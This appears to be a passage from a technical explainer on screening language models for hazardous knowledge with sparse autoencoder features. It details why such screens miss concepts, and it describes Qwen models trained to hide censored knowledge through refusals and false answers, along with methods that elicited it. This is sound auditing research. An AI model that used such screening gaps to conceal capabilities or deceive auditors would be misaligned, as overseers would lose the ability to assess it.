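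The test was applied to a set of about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but among 1,347 that scored highly for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures. People who did not know where each text came from judged 62 that had failed to activate a feature, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

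Larger feature sets had lower average sensitivity across seven types of autoencoder. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrower feature fires in place of a general one. An auditor who chooses a larger set is more likely to have a feature for a narrow hazard, but that feature may fire less consistently.

Low sensitivity lowers the correlation measured by a screen. Suppose a concept appears in 4% of the hazardous questions and in no harmless ones. A feature that always detects it has a correlation of 0.14 and passes the threshold of 0.104. At 50% sensitivity, the correlation is 0.10 and the feature narrowly fails. At 20% sensitivity, the correlation is 0.06.

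Tian and colleagues could not test the rarest features, because they needed 15 activating texts for each one from a sample of 2 million tokens. They also dropped features that stopped firing when they shortened the texts. In the sets of 1 million features, these two filters removed 79% on average. The published rates therefore describe fairly common and simple features, and may not hold for a feature tied to a rare hazard.

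### Concepts without a feature of their own

A concept may also have no dedicated feature. Templeton and colleagues checked this by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming a concept and taking the five most active features at the last token. A person then judged whether any of those features' descriptions specifically matched the concept. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but even the set of 34 million features covered only about 60% of the boroughs.

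How often a concept appeared in the training data largely determined whether it had a feature. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimate that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features, roughly 80 times as many. A dangerous technique that few people write about could easily be that rare.

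The information may still be in a combination of other features. In their example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State would together be enough to identify New York City. A screen could keep both features if each is more common among hazardous prompts than harmless ones. If each is equally common in both groups, the signal exists only in the combination, and the auditor would have to search pairs of features.

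Other concepts do not suit single features because they vary along a scale or around a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week as points on curved shapes. Moving the activations along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect its behaviour.

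An autoencoder can represent such a shape with a few features that together act as coordinates for the whole shape, or with many features that each cover a small stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two, which they call dilution. Many overlapping features fire, some for a narrow range of values and others for a wide one, and no single feature represents the whole concept.

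Splitting a concept across many features can hide it from a screen. Suppose all hazardous prompts are spread evenly over the upper half of a concept's scale, and all harmless ones over the lower half. A single feature measuring position on that scale would have a correlation of 0.87 with the label. If 40 features each cover an equal stretch instead, each of the 20 in the upper half fires on 5% of hazardous prompts and has a correlation of only 0.16. With 100 features, the correlation falls to 0.10, and a screen with a threshold of 0.104 would miss them all.

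Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of features that fire together more or less often than expected. This recovered the original shapes in artificial data and found new ones in real models. An auditor could score each group as a unit. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the approach is unreliable while features have such mixed ranges, but they regard it as the best available until researchers develop other kinds of features.

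Curved concepts could also crowd out rare ones. An autoencoder can keep reducing its error by using more features to cover a common shape, which leaves fewer for concepts it has not yet represented. Michaud and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct concepts. They do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way. In their tests on artificial shapes, autoencoders did not use large numbers of features on points that also varied in distance from the centre, so the problem may not arise if real concepts vary in the same way.

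### What the autoencoder leaves out

A feature set's published accuracy, usually given as the share of variance in the activations that it reproduces, can be a very misleading measure of its coverage. In many models, a few enormous values put most of the variance along a single direction, so an autoencoder that reproduces this direction well scores highly whatever else it misses.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that feature sets for Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the error elsewhere is about 1/(1 − w) times the published error. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this factor was roughly 890. Across the models in the study, standard feature sets missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant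 direction.

Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error outside that direction by 34% in the Qwen model, but by less than 5% in the others. Most of that error therefore remains even with better training. Before using a released feature set, the auditor can measure its error outside the dominant direction.

The variance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may not contain any information about danger. To check, the auditor can subtract the reconstruction from the activations and train a classifier on the remainder. If the classifier predicts the label on new prompts, the remainder contains relevant information that no column of the table fully captures. The feature set may still include the concept, because an autoencoder that reproduces a feature too weakly also leaves part of it in the remainder. If the classifier fails, the auditor has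 some reassurance, but only about information that this kind of classifier can find in these prompts.

### Knowledge the prompts never call on

Even a perfect feature set would not be enough if the prompts never made the model use its knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies this problem in Chinese models trained to hide what they know about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models refuse to discuss these subjects or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge.

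The main tests covered two Qwen3 models and 90 questions on 12 censored subjects, with more than 1,500 facts that a truthful model could mention. For a separate investigation of features, the researchers trained autoencoders with about 65,000 features on ordinary web text and conversations. They recorded the features at the start of the model's reply, where they had inserted a rewording of the question as the opening words. Each feature's score was

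(average activation − usual activation) × log(1 / share of tokens on which it fires).

The formula resembles one that search engines use to find distinctive words. For the same rise in activation, a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 gets four times the weight of one that fires on one token in ten. The score needs no labels and favours rare features, which can hardly pass a correlation screen.

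The researchers interpreted the features by generating descriptions from text with no keywords related to the censored subjects. Otherwise, a description could have revealed a fact that came from the text rather than from the model.

A few features seemed to offer a clue. For a question about how Falun Gong practitioners outside China organise protests, one active feature concerned handing out leaflets, which practitioners often do. But most features only reflected the words that had activated them. Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that the features extracted the knowledge effectively, and left them out of the main comparison. They did not rule out better results with future models.

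Simpler methods worked much better. The models revealed more facts when they continued plain text outside the usual chat format, when the prompt included 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, or after training on general examples of honesty. Across ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% afterward, although the training data did not mention the censored subjects.

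The study did not test a labelled screen, so it does not show that one would fail. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on unrelated pairs of conversations. In each pair, the model gave the same answer after being instructed to be honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other. These classifiers often distinguished the models' false answers from their true ones, so a screen with truthful and untruthful answers as labels might find features related to honesty. An auditor could use such features to detect that a model is hiding something, but not to learn what it is hiding.

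Screening may miss knowledge that a model does not use while its features are recorded. If a feature never fires on the prompts, its column is all zeros and cannot correlate with anything. If it fires only when the model writes out a detailed answer, a table built from the prompts alone will miss it. The biosecurity design has this weakness because it records features while the model reads a multiple-choice question. The recovery test would not expose the problem, because the auditor decides when the artificial features fire.

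The auditor can reduce this risk by getting the model to use its knowledge before screening. The auditor could first try the methods that worked on the censored models and record the features while the model writes its answers. If the model produces dangerous answers, the auditor knows that it has the capability and needs the screen only to find the features involved. If it does not, and the screen finds nothing, the auditor cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.
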